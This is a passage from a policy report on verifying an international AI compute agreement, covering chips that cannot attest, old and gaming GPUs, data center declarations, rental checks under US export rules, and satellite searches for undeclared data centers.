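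Even for Hopper and Blackwell, the table shows only where the feature exists. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* ties support to particular combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and mode, so an honest owner with the wrong firmware may be unable to provide a report. Support also varies within a generation. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms that the DGX Spark, a small Blackwell computer, does not support confidential computing.

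Large systems may be a bigger gap. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* notes that most Blackwell GPUs ship in racks of 72 that combine them with NVIDIA's Grace processors. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential-computing services, reports that NVIDIA did not announce Confidential Bare Metal, a mode for existing Grace Blackwell systems, until 21 October 2026. Customers using this mode have to build and secure the whole software stack themselves, so a verifier would have to examine each customer's stack before interpreting the measurements.

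There appears to be no public count of how many GPUs run with confidential computing switched on. The nearest figure is for NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which covers about 100,000 GPUs.

### How quickly the old share shrinks

Suppose every chip made after some cutoff date can attest and the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor g each year. If no chips fail, the share of the stock that predates the cutoff after t years is

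old share = 1 / g<sup>t</sup>

With g at 2.5, old chips fall to 40 percent of the stock after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. The main argument for waiting is that a verifier could concentrate on new chips while growth makes the old ones unimportant.

The calculation assumes steady growth. Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 describes the capacity added each quarter, and the total stock grows at the same rate only if the additions have followed that trend for a long time. The stock will grow about 2.25-fold in 2026 if it rises from 20 million to 45 million H100e. With a cutoff at the end of 2026, and sales still growing 2.5-fold a year, the old share would be 42, 17 and 7 percent after one, two and three years. A real slowdown would matter much more:

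| Growth after the cutoff | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Stock grows 1.5-fold a year | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| Sales stay at 25 million H100e a year, from a stock of 45 million | 64% | 47% | 38% |

An agreement could itself cause such a slowdown. If governments capped chip production to make AI development safer, the chips that cannot attest would stay important for longer.

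The choice of cutoff matters even more. If only NVIDIA GPUs older than Hopper count as too old, their share is already down to a few percent. But a determined state may be able to defeat current security features, and Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing. If the first chip that rival governments trust goes on sale at the start of 2028, and sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year until then, chips equivalent to more than 100 million H100s will have been sold before it.

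### The same chips can do more each year

Older chips can supply a smaller share of computing power without becoming fewer. In a separate series on NVIDIA's chips, Epoch AI estimates that Ampere GPUs supplied 87 percent of those chips' total computing power at the end of 2022 and 21 percent at the end of 2024. Ampere's own computing power rose by about 11 percent over those two years, from 7.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 8.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, but its share fell because Hopper's grew much faster.

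If these are 16-bit rates, the Ampere and Volta GPUs at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about 900,000 H100s. Epoch AI's newer sales data imply fewer A100s and a total of roughly 600,000. Either way, the old GPUs could carry out 20 to 30 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days.

Better algorithms and data also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Scher and Thiergart list this progress among the core difficulties of verification. If efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the same chips could do what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. To cancel that gain, 96 percent of the chips would have to fail.

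Threefold is close to the best-known estimate, but the published range is wide. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a halving time of 8 months, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 14 months.

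| Estimate | Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 1.8-fold | 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 5.3-fold | 150-fold |

Old chips may not benefit from every improvement. For example, the A100 can't calculate in the 8-bit floating-point format that developers use to speed up training on newer GPUs. Both studies also measure progress on particular benchmarks, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the old chips would become about five times as useful in three years.

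### Why the rule decides which figure matters

If an agreement covers only training runs as large as the biggest one in the world, the old chips' share of the total is a reasonable guide to how much they matter. The largest run with a public estimate took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and all the Ampere and Volta GPUs together could complete four to six runs of that size in 100 days. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, two years later they couldn't complete even one frontier run in that time, and old hardware would be a minor concern.

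A rule about a fixed capability is different, because the compute needed to reach that capability falls as training becomes more efficient. Suppose governments want to stop anyone from training a model that could help design a biological weapon, and training one takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. That is 100 days' work for 29,000 H100s or about 92,000 A100s. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, about 1,100 H100s or 3,400 A100s could do it in the same time three years later. A group of old GPUs that was too small to matter when the agreement began could then be enough for a violation, even if no chips had been added.

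Under a fixed-capability rule, the verifier has to lower its threshold for old chips every year. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after three years. Eventually the verifier would be looking for clusters too small to distinguish from ordinary university equipment.

### How long old GPUs remain useful

Older GPUs will wear out, but probably too slowly to solve the problem. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years, and according to its sales database, many sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. By this estimate, the oldest A100s, which shipped in June 2020, should be near the end of their lives, while the last ones sold should have years left.

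Failures during large training runs offer a rough check on how long GPUs last. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 9 percent of the GPUs a year. Many faulty GPUs work again after a reset or repair, so fewer are probably lost permanently. But even if 9 percent failed permanently each year, three-quarters would still work after three years and more than half after six.

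Owners usually retire chips for economic reasons, before the hardware fails. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the US think tank IFP, finds that developers have used recent generations for frontier training for about four years. The State of AI Report describes Ampere in October 2026 as a legacy generation with no new clusters and several owners retiring theirs. Retirement may be the riskiest stage of a chip's life for a verifier, because a retired A100 in full working order can go from a well-known data center to a reseller with few records.

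Researchers still use these chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts about 15,300 citations of the A100 in AI papers, nearly the same as a year earlier and more than the 9,800 for the H100 and H200 combined. Citations of the V100 fell 34 percent. Old GPUs therefore have many legitimate users, who would object to a rule that treated every A100 as suspicious.

Older GPUs cost more to run because they use more power per operation. By Epoch AI's figures, an A100 uses about 1.8 times as much as an H100 and 2.7 times as much as a B200, a Blackwell chip. The 92,000 A100s in the example would draw about 74 megawatts with cooling and other equipment, compared with 41 megawatts for 29,000 H100s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 100 days would cost about $14 million instead of $8 million. The extra $6 million would not deter a government, but drawing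 33 more megawatts would make the site harder to hide.

Older GPUs have slower connections, but they also compute more slowly, which makes the connections less of an obstacle. NVIDIA rates the links between GPUs in a server at 600 gigabytes per second for the A100 and 900 for the H100, but the A100 computes only about a third as fast, so it has more bandwidth for each operation. Coordinating three times as many chips is a greater difficulty. At the failure rate Meta saw, failures would interrupt a run on 92,000 GPUs about 23 times a day, compared with seven times on 29,000. Good engineering can handle many interruptions. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, before H100s were widely available, so older chips can clearly support a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

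### Gaming GPUs in servers

NVIDIA's gaming GPUs are another source of compute that the sales estimates leave out. The RTX 4090, from 2022, performs about 1.65 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in 16-bit training arithmetic, a sixth of an H100's rate. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and lacks the fast direct links that connect data-center GPUs.

These limits have not kept gaming GPUs out of data centers. Since 2023, the technology press has reported on workshops in China that remove the processor from RTX 4090 cards and mount it on a new board with a cooler suited to servers. Some workshops also double the memory to 48 gigabytes. A registry that identified these cards by the number printed on the original board would no longer be able to track them after the processor was moved.

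About 174,000 RTX 4090s would match the peak computing rate of the 29,000 H100s. A real run would probably need many more, because slow links between cards and small memory would reduce utilization, so gaming GPUs are a poor choice for a secret frontier run. They matter more for reaching a fixed level of capability, because the computing required falls as training methods improve. If it falls threefold each year, the same calculation gives about 6,400 cards after three years, which one wealthy buyer could collect.

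A verifier could look for unusual concentrations of gaming GPUs instead of registering gaming PCs. It could check, for example, workshops that convert these GPUs and companies that buy thousands of server boards for them. This would leave home users alone, but it would miss a buyer who converted the GPUs in-house.

### What to do with the old chips

A verifier that knows where the old GPUs are has several options, which differ mainly in whether the owner can keep using the chips.

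| Remedy | Can the owner use the chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of old clusters above a size limit | Yes | Owners can stay below the limit |
| External sensors and network taps | Yes | The strongest versions still need development |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Yes, mostly to run trained models | Inspectors must prevent rewiring |
| Sealed storage | No, but they could take them back | The chips return if the agreement collapses |
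| Buy-back | No | A violator will not sell |
| Supervised destruction | No | Inspectors must recognize dummies |

A register is the cheapest place to start, but owners just below its size limit could pool their chips. With a limit of 5,000 A100s, the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would take 19 sites of about that size today. If training efficiency triples each year, one site could train an equally capable model after three years. To keep covering models of the same capability, the limit would therefore have to fall over time, and more owners would have to register each year.

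Adding sensors outside the chips could make old clusters easier to monitor without replacing them. Baker and colleagues think power sensors and some network taps could be added to existing hardware, although the strongest taps would require redesigned equipment around the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure that would sit beside the AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and control which other chips it could communicate with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. For now, inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to check that they stay there.

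Restricting connections may suit old GPUs particularly well. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The outside link can carry a model's answers but is too slow for the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. A group of 128 A100s working alone at 40 percent utilization would perform about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The owner could still earn money by running trained models on the chips.

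Sealed storage might be easier to negotiate than destruction because neither side gives up its hardware permanently. Inspectors would seal the containers and return at random times to check them. But a government could leave the agreement, break the seals and have a working cluster as soon as it reinstalled the chips.

Destruction removes that risk, but inspectors must be sure that each item is a working GPU. Old chips cannot sign a challenge, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that labels are weak evidence. Inspectors could run a demanding test calculation on a random sample before destroying the batch. A dummy or a slower GPU relabeled as an A100 would fail.

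A buy-back would give owners a reason to hand in chips that the verifier didn't know about. Judging from Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA sold about a million Ampere GPUs in 2022 and 2023. Buying all of them at the original price of roughly $12,000 each would cost about $12 billion, and used chips should cost less. Buying the roughly 4.3 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) sold by late 2025 would cost more than $100 billion at $25,000 each. Buy-backs are realistic for Ampere but probably not for Hopper, unless governments wait until Hopper prices fall. The program should pay only for working chips, or owners will sell the broken ones and keep the rest.

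## Declaring AI data centers and who uses them

A verifier must know where a site is before it can count the chips there or fit sensors to them. An agreement could provide most of this information by requiring owners to declare every AI data center above a certain size. Declarations also give inspectors specific numbers to check. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, so a verifier would not always have to prove what the chips were doing.

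### What a declaration should contain

| Entry | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Address and floor plan | Inspectors know where to go and which rooms to expect |
| Owner of the building, owner of the chips, and operator | These may be three companies with different records |
| Chip models and counts | They set the most computation the site could do |
| Power and cooling capacity | It limits how many chips could run there, declared or not |
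| Network layout | It determines which chips could share a training run, including chips at other sites |
| Tenants and their share of the chips | It connects the hardware to the developers who use it |
| Planned changes | Inspectors can visit before the new equipment is running |

Public information is a poor substitute for a declared list of AI data centers and their users. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States from news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which made up 36 percent of total investment.

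Planned sites also matter because the industry is growing fast. In November 2026, only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects had begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA. A declaration limited to working sites would have left out the other 62.

### Choosing a threshold

The parties have to decide how large a site must be before its owner has to declare it. They could set the threshold in chips, megawatts or operations per second. The table compares these measures for three NVIDIA GPUs, using power figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The GB200 is a Blackwell model that NVIDIA sells in large racks. The last column uses the threshold in the US export rule of November 2026, which is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

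| GPU | 1,000 chips, in H100e | 10 megawatts of servers, in H100e | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 320 | 3,400 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 1,000 | 6,900 | 760 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 12,100 | 300 |

A chip count is easy to inspect, but 1,000 GB200s have about eight times the computing power of 1,000 A100s. An owner could stay below a limit of 1,000 chips for years while gaining computing power with every upgrade.

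Outsiders can check a data center's power use more easily, because its utility knows how much power it supplies. But newer chips do more computation per megawatt, and a power threshold also covers data centers without AI chips. The EU's energy-reporting duty applies above 500 kilowatts, according to the European Commission. That is enough power for about 340 H100s, so the threshold would cover any cluster large enough to concern a verifier, along with many ordinary servers.

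Operations per second are the closest of the three to training compute, but the verifier has to trust the chip's stated peak rate, and the parties have to agree on a number format. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. An owner would need about 100,000 H100s to reach it in 16-bit arithmetic, or 50,000 in 8-bit. Either way, the owner of 29,000 H100s, enough for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would not have had to report them.

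The order also covered only machines in a single data center, so an owner could have avoided it by dividing a cluster between two buildings. The 2026 export rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition could still miss sites that are linked only after their owner declares them, so the declaration should include the network layout and any planned changes to it.

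A sensible rule would combine two thresholds. Owners would declare every data center above a few megawatts, whatever it contained, and every cluster above a certain peak computing rate, however little power it used. An owner could not then keep inspectors out of a large building just by claiming it held no AI chips.

### How many owners report

The EU's energy-reporting rules provide the best public evidence of how data center owners respond to a duty to report. The first reports were due in September 2024, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*. About 770 sites reported, roughly 36 percent of the more than 2,000 that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. That percentage is uncertain because no member state could provide full information on how many data centers it had, according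 to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*.

If the 36 percent figure is right, nearly 1,400 sites did not report. Each should have had at least 500 kilowatts, so their combined capacity was at least 680 megawatts, enough for about 470,000 H100s. Most of these sites probably contain ordinary servers, but a verifier could not confirm that without reports. Even complete reports would not be enough, because they mainly cover energy, water and waste heat rather than chips or tenants.

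Many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. Others worried that their data would be made public. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that the European Commission promised to keep individual reports confidential, but the Netherlands published all of its 2024 forms, and operators feared that other countries would do the same. It also reports that these concerns compromised the second round of reporting in 2025.

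This was a new environmental rule, and few of the owners who didn't report were likely to be hiding anything. An AI agreement with penalties and inspectors should get a better response. But ordinary neglect makes a violator harder to notice, because a missing report is no reason for suspicion when 1,400 sites fail to report. If 99 percent of 2,100 sites reported, inspectors could visit the other 21.

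The United States has produced less evidence. Under the 2023 order, owners had to report the existence, location and computing power of each large cluster. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports, but it had not finalized them when the order was revoked four months later. No public figure appears to exist for how many owners reported.

A US survey of cryptocurrency miners' energy use also failed. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration ordered miners, who also fill large buildings with specialized chips, to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A duty to declare AI data centers would need a firm legal basis from the start.

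China's official national total for AI computing capacity was 1,882 exaflops, or 1.882 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, the South China Morning Post reported in April 2026. Chinese statistics on AI computing usually refer to 16-bit arithmetic. If this one does, the total equals about 1.9 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated was inside the country. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals half as much. The apparent agreement is mildly reassuring about the rough size of China's stock, but inspectors can't use a national total to locate data centers or identify their tenants.

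### Testing a declared site

Inspectors can count the racks in a data center and check for dummy chips by having a random sample of the chips sign a fresh number. They can also count network ports, since each GPU in a large training cluster usually has its own port. These counts cover only the rooms that inspectors enter, but measurements of power and heat can cover the whole building.

Suppose an owner declares 20,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the server power for each at 1,275 watts and estimates that switches and other computing equipment add 0 to 35 percent. The expected load is therefore 25.5 to 34.4 megawatts. The difference of about 9 megawatts could supply roughly 6,000 more H100s, so inspectors have to measure the extra equipment's power use at the site rather than rely on a general estimate.

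A data center's power use also doesn't show which chips it is running. The 29 megawatts that 20,000 H100s would typically need could instead supply about 13,900 GB200s, which have as much computing capacity as 35,000 H100s. Malaysia's planned disclosures would include electricity use, which officials could compare with GPU imports. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that variation in real power draw and a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. Power data are much more useful once inspectors have confirmed the chip models in person.

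Another part of the Malaysian plan could help verifiers by accident. The Vanguard USA reports that operators will have to pay for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. An honest operator with 50 megawatts to spare would have a reason to give it up, so a large unexplained surplus would become more suspicious.

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so inspectors can check the power meters against the cooling system. For water cooling,

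heat removed (kW) = 4.2 × water flow (kg/s) × temperature rise (°C)

A load of 29 megawatts would warm about 690 kilograms of water per second by 10 degrees Celsius. If the cooling system removed 40 megawatts of heat while the power meters showed 29, the building might have an undeclared source of power, such as on-site generators.

Both measurements can miss a room with its own power supply and cooling. Such a room could be small, since about 160 racks of GB200s provide 29,000 H100e and might fit, with aisles between them, into roughly 500 square meters. The racks would need about 24 megawatts, which requires heavy cables and large cooling pipes. Inspectors are most likely to find these during construction, before walls and floors cover them.

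Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent. States give the IAEA design information about new nuclear facilities, and inspectors can visit during construction to compare the building with the drawings. At a data center, inspectors could trace every power line, cooling pipe and fiber duct to a declared room, then return after each expansion. In an existing building, they could compare the inside and outside dimensions and trace cables from the substation, but they would be less sure that they had found everything.

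Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing staff, who may know about equipment or customers that inspectors have missed, because inconsistencies in their answers may reveal a violation. How well this works depends on whether accomplices can lie without being detected.

### When the user is not the owner

A site can pass every physical check and still train a model for a developer whose name is not in the declaration. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) recounts a possible example reported by The New York Times. Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Megaspeed, reportedly operated NVIDIA chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. A declaration that listed only the building's owner would have left out both the operator and the user. In late November, Malaysian agencies were still checking the facts about Speedmatrix,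 and the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times.

To find an undeclared tenant, the verifier can compare several records. Compute accounting can reveal working chip-hours that belong to no declared tenant. Each rental that a cloud company reports should also match one that a developer reports. Payments provide a further check:

average chips rented = annual payments / (price per chip-hour × 8,760)

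Renting 29,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, a large sum to leave out of a company's accounts.

Epoch AI has used spending to check its estimate of OpenAI's compute. Its main method converts the company's disclosed power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, into chips using NVIDIA's sales mix, which gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Its other method uses OpenAI's reported cloud spending and gives 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000 H100e, and the difference is enough compute for four training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A verifier with access to invoices should be able to make a more accurate estimate than researchers working from press reports.

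Payment records are less helpful when the owner and user belong to the same company. Google DeepMind, for example, gets its compute from its parent company, so there may be no invoice to compare. The verifier would need internal allocation records, which the company could alter more easily than a bill that another company also has on record.

The parties must also agree on who counts as a user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this may use up to about 25 percent as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may have no power to switch those chips to research. For a rule about training, it would therefore make sense to list the company that controls the workload as the user and any other company that supplies or receives the model separately.

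A government can seek tenant information from the operator even when the data center is abroad. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset, US companies operate 18 percent of non-US projects, or 48 percent when weighted by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the weighted share is 56 percent. The US government might therefore be able to require customer records for much of the computing power abroad. These shares are rough because investment is only a proxy for computing power, and the data end in 2024 and cover China poorly. Other countries may object to US demands for records from data centers in their territory.

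### How much compute China rents

Outsiders know little about who rents AI chips. For example, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents.

The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracts chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent out computing, which leaves about 16 million. Removing the compute used by leading US AI developers leaves 11 million, and a closer look at smaller buyers lowers that to 9 million. This is all the compute available to rent, so Chinese use could be that high only if nobody else rented any. The lower bound is the total that journalists have reported Chinese companies renting. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate.

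ChinaTalk's simulation gave an estimate of about 1 million H100e. In a separate analysis, ChinaTalk estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100e from how much computing Chinese companies appeared to need. Subtracting the estimated 1.8 million inside China also gives about 1 million. The analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the analyst who estimated demand admits that the work involved a lot of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

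Even King's lower bound is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A single contract can provide enough chips for a large training run. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. These have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s. Carnegie describes such rentals as open and legal under US law at the time. A search for missing chips would not have found this cluster, since the chips could all have been where their owner said they were.

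### Customer checks under the November 2026 rule

Some of these rentals now require a US license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the 12 million TPP threshold to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Enough H100s to reach the threshold could perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilization, far less than a frontier training run needs.

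Chip suppliers have to ask whether a data center's customers fall under the rule. The National Law Review explains that if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before proceeding. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a supplier also needs a license if it is aware of a high probability that a data center will exceed the limit. The same article says the rule covers the use of remote computing to train models for Chinese companies, so a company could not avoid it by having someone else do the training.

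The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data center later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

This deadline may lead companies to disclose hidden rentals, but applying for a license could look like an admission of past violations, because BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned such services, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A court might reject that interpretation. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. Congress could reduce the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over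 remote access. The bill was still pending in early December, according to The Standard.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, is also hard to check. An operator has to file a notice with BIS and use the exempt computing only for that purpose. But GPUs that run a recommender can also train a language model, and BIS cannot tell from a customer's name which they are doing. It would need evidence about the workload, such as signed logs or power measurements.

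A Chinese company could also rent slightly less than the threshold from each of about 40 unconnected data centers and control as much computing power as 29,000 H100s. If it linked them for one training run, they might count as linked data centers under the rule, but each operator would see only its own rental and might not know about the other 39. Someone would have to combine customer records from all the data centers to detect this, and the rule leaves most of those records with the operators.

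The rule does not cover tenants from most other countries. A US developer could rent a second cluster abroad and omit it from its declaration without triggering these customer checks.

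## Searching for undeclared data centers

Declarations cover only the sites that owners report, so the verifier also has to search for undeclared buildings to rule out a large cluster elsewhere (subgoal 2.B). The best public example of such a search is Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers. Most companies in the database do little to disguise their buildings. A government agency could spend far more on searching than Epoch AI does, but it might face an owner who was trying to hide a data center.

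### From a lead to a building

The search usually starts with written leads, which Epoch AI collects from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, it learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, its researchers looked through satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also found some sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

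Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Local permits can then provide more detail. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and power of its generators. Some permit applications also include blueprints and the owner's name.

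This works best where governments publish permits, and most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Even there, an unknown owner is only weak evidence of a violation, because honest developers can be secretive too. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that developers often use obscure holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC.

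### From cooling equipment to chips

As in a declared data center, the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

computing power supply = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = computing power supply / (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

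The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. If the chip model is unknown, the researchers infer it from the chips the owner was buying at the time.

A count at one Google building in Omaha found seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. A model using these figures estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit implied. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts of computing equipment and 199,000 H100 equivalents.

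Not every estimate is this good. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In an earlier version of the warning, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI attributed this to fan speed. Errors have been smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, and the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But the researchers had adjusted the model to fit some of these figures, so errors could be larger at new sites. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

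Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Is 15 percent the share found or the share missing?

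In an article about hidden data centers, 404 Media quoted Epoch AI as saying that "this subset is an estimated 15%" of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered. The 15 percent was the share that Epoch AI had found, not the share that was hidden. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) states that the 13 US sites in the database at its launch held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then. The other 85 percent was outside the database.

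Coverage has since tripled. Epoch AI estimates that the database included 45 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. If the world had about 40 million H100e by then, the database was missing about 22 million, with a 90 percent interval from 9 to 28 million.

Most of that missing compute is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI hasn't added yet, since it concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But a verifier could not tell from the database whether the missing 22 million H100e included a hidden cluster of the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

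### How large a site has to be

Epoch AI says that it is more likely to miss smaller data centers, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. The table compares this 100-megawatt threshold with the power needed by three clusters, sized for 100-day runs of roughly 10<sup>25</sup>, 10<sup>26</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The power figures include networking, cooling and other overheads, based on Epoch AI's factors. They show the peak power a site must be able to supply, so average use would be lower.

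| Cluster | Peak power with H100s | Peak power with GB200s | Compared with 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 H100e | 5–6 MW | 3–3.5 MW | Far below |
| 30,000 H100e | 52–61 MW | 30–35 MW | Below |
| 150,000 H100e | 260–305 MW | 150–175 MW | Above |

Only the largest cluster is clearly in the range that Epoch AI covers best. Epoch AI could miss a site big enough for a secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even if the owner did nothing to hide it.

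A search designed for smaller sites might do better. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. They equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100e, a ratio that fits newer chips better than actual H100s. Their evidence is a test of Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. This is encouraging, but it is one test, and such a test can include only data centers that someone has already found.

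Cooling equipment is another reason for a limit near 10 megawatts. At that size, a data center usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A cluster of 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with cooling units like those on many ordinary buildings.

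Including smaller data centers in the search also increases the number of candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit a thousand suspicious sites, but visiting 30,000 would be very difficult.

More efficient chips will make hidden clusters harder to spot. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a new cluster of 30,000 H100e would need only 7 to 9 megawatts, too little for Clymer's program to recognize it.

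### What satellite images are good for

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents two case studies by a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database. The first follows the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from May 2024 to November 2025. In April 2025, the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August.

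In the second case study, the analyst identified three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and two kinds of cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Aerial photographs had earlier shown 35 gas turbines at the site when xAI had permits for only 15.

In both cases, the analyst already knew where to look. The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic to identify. The first image of Ajman, taken five months before the developer announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards but nothing to indicate that the building would be a data center.

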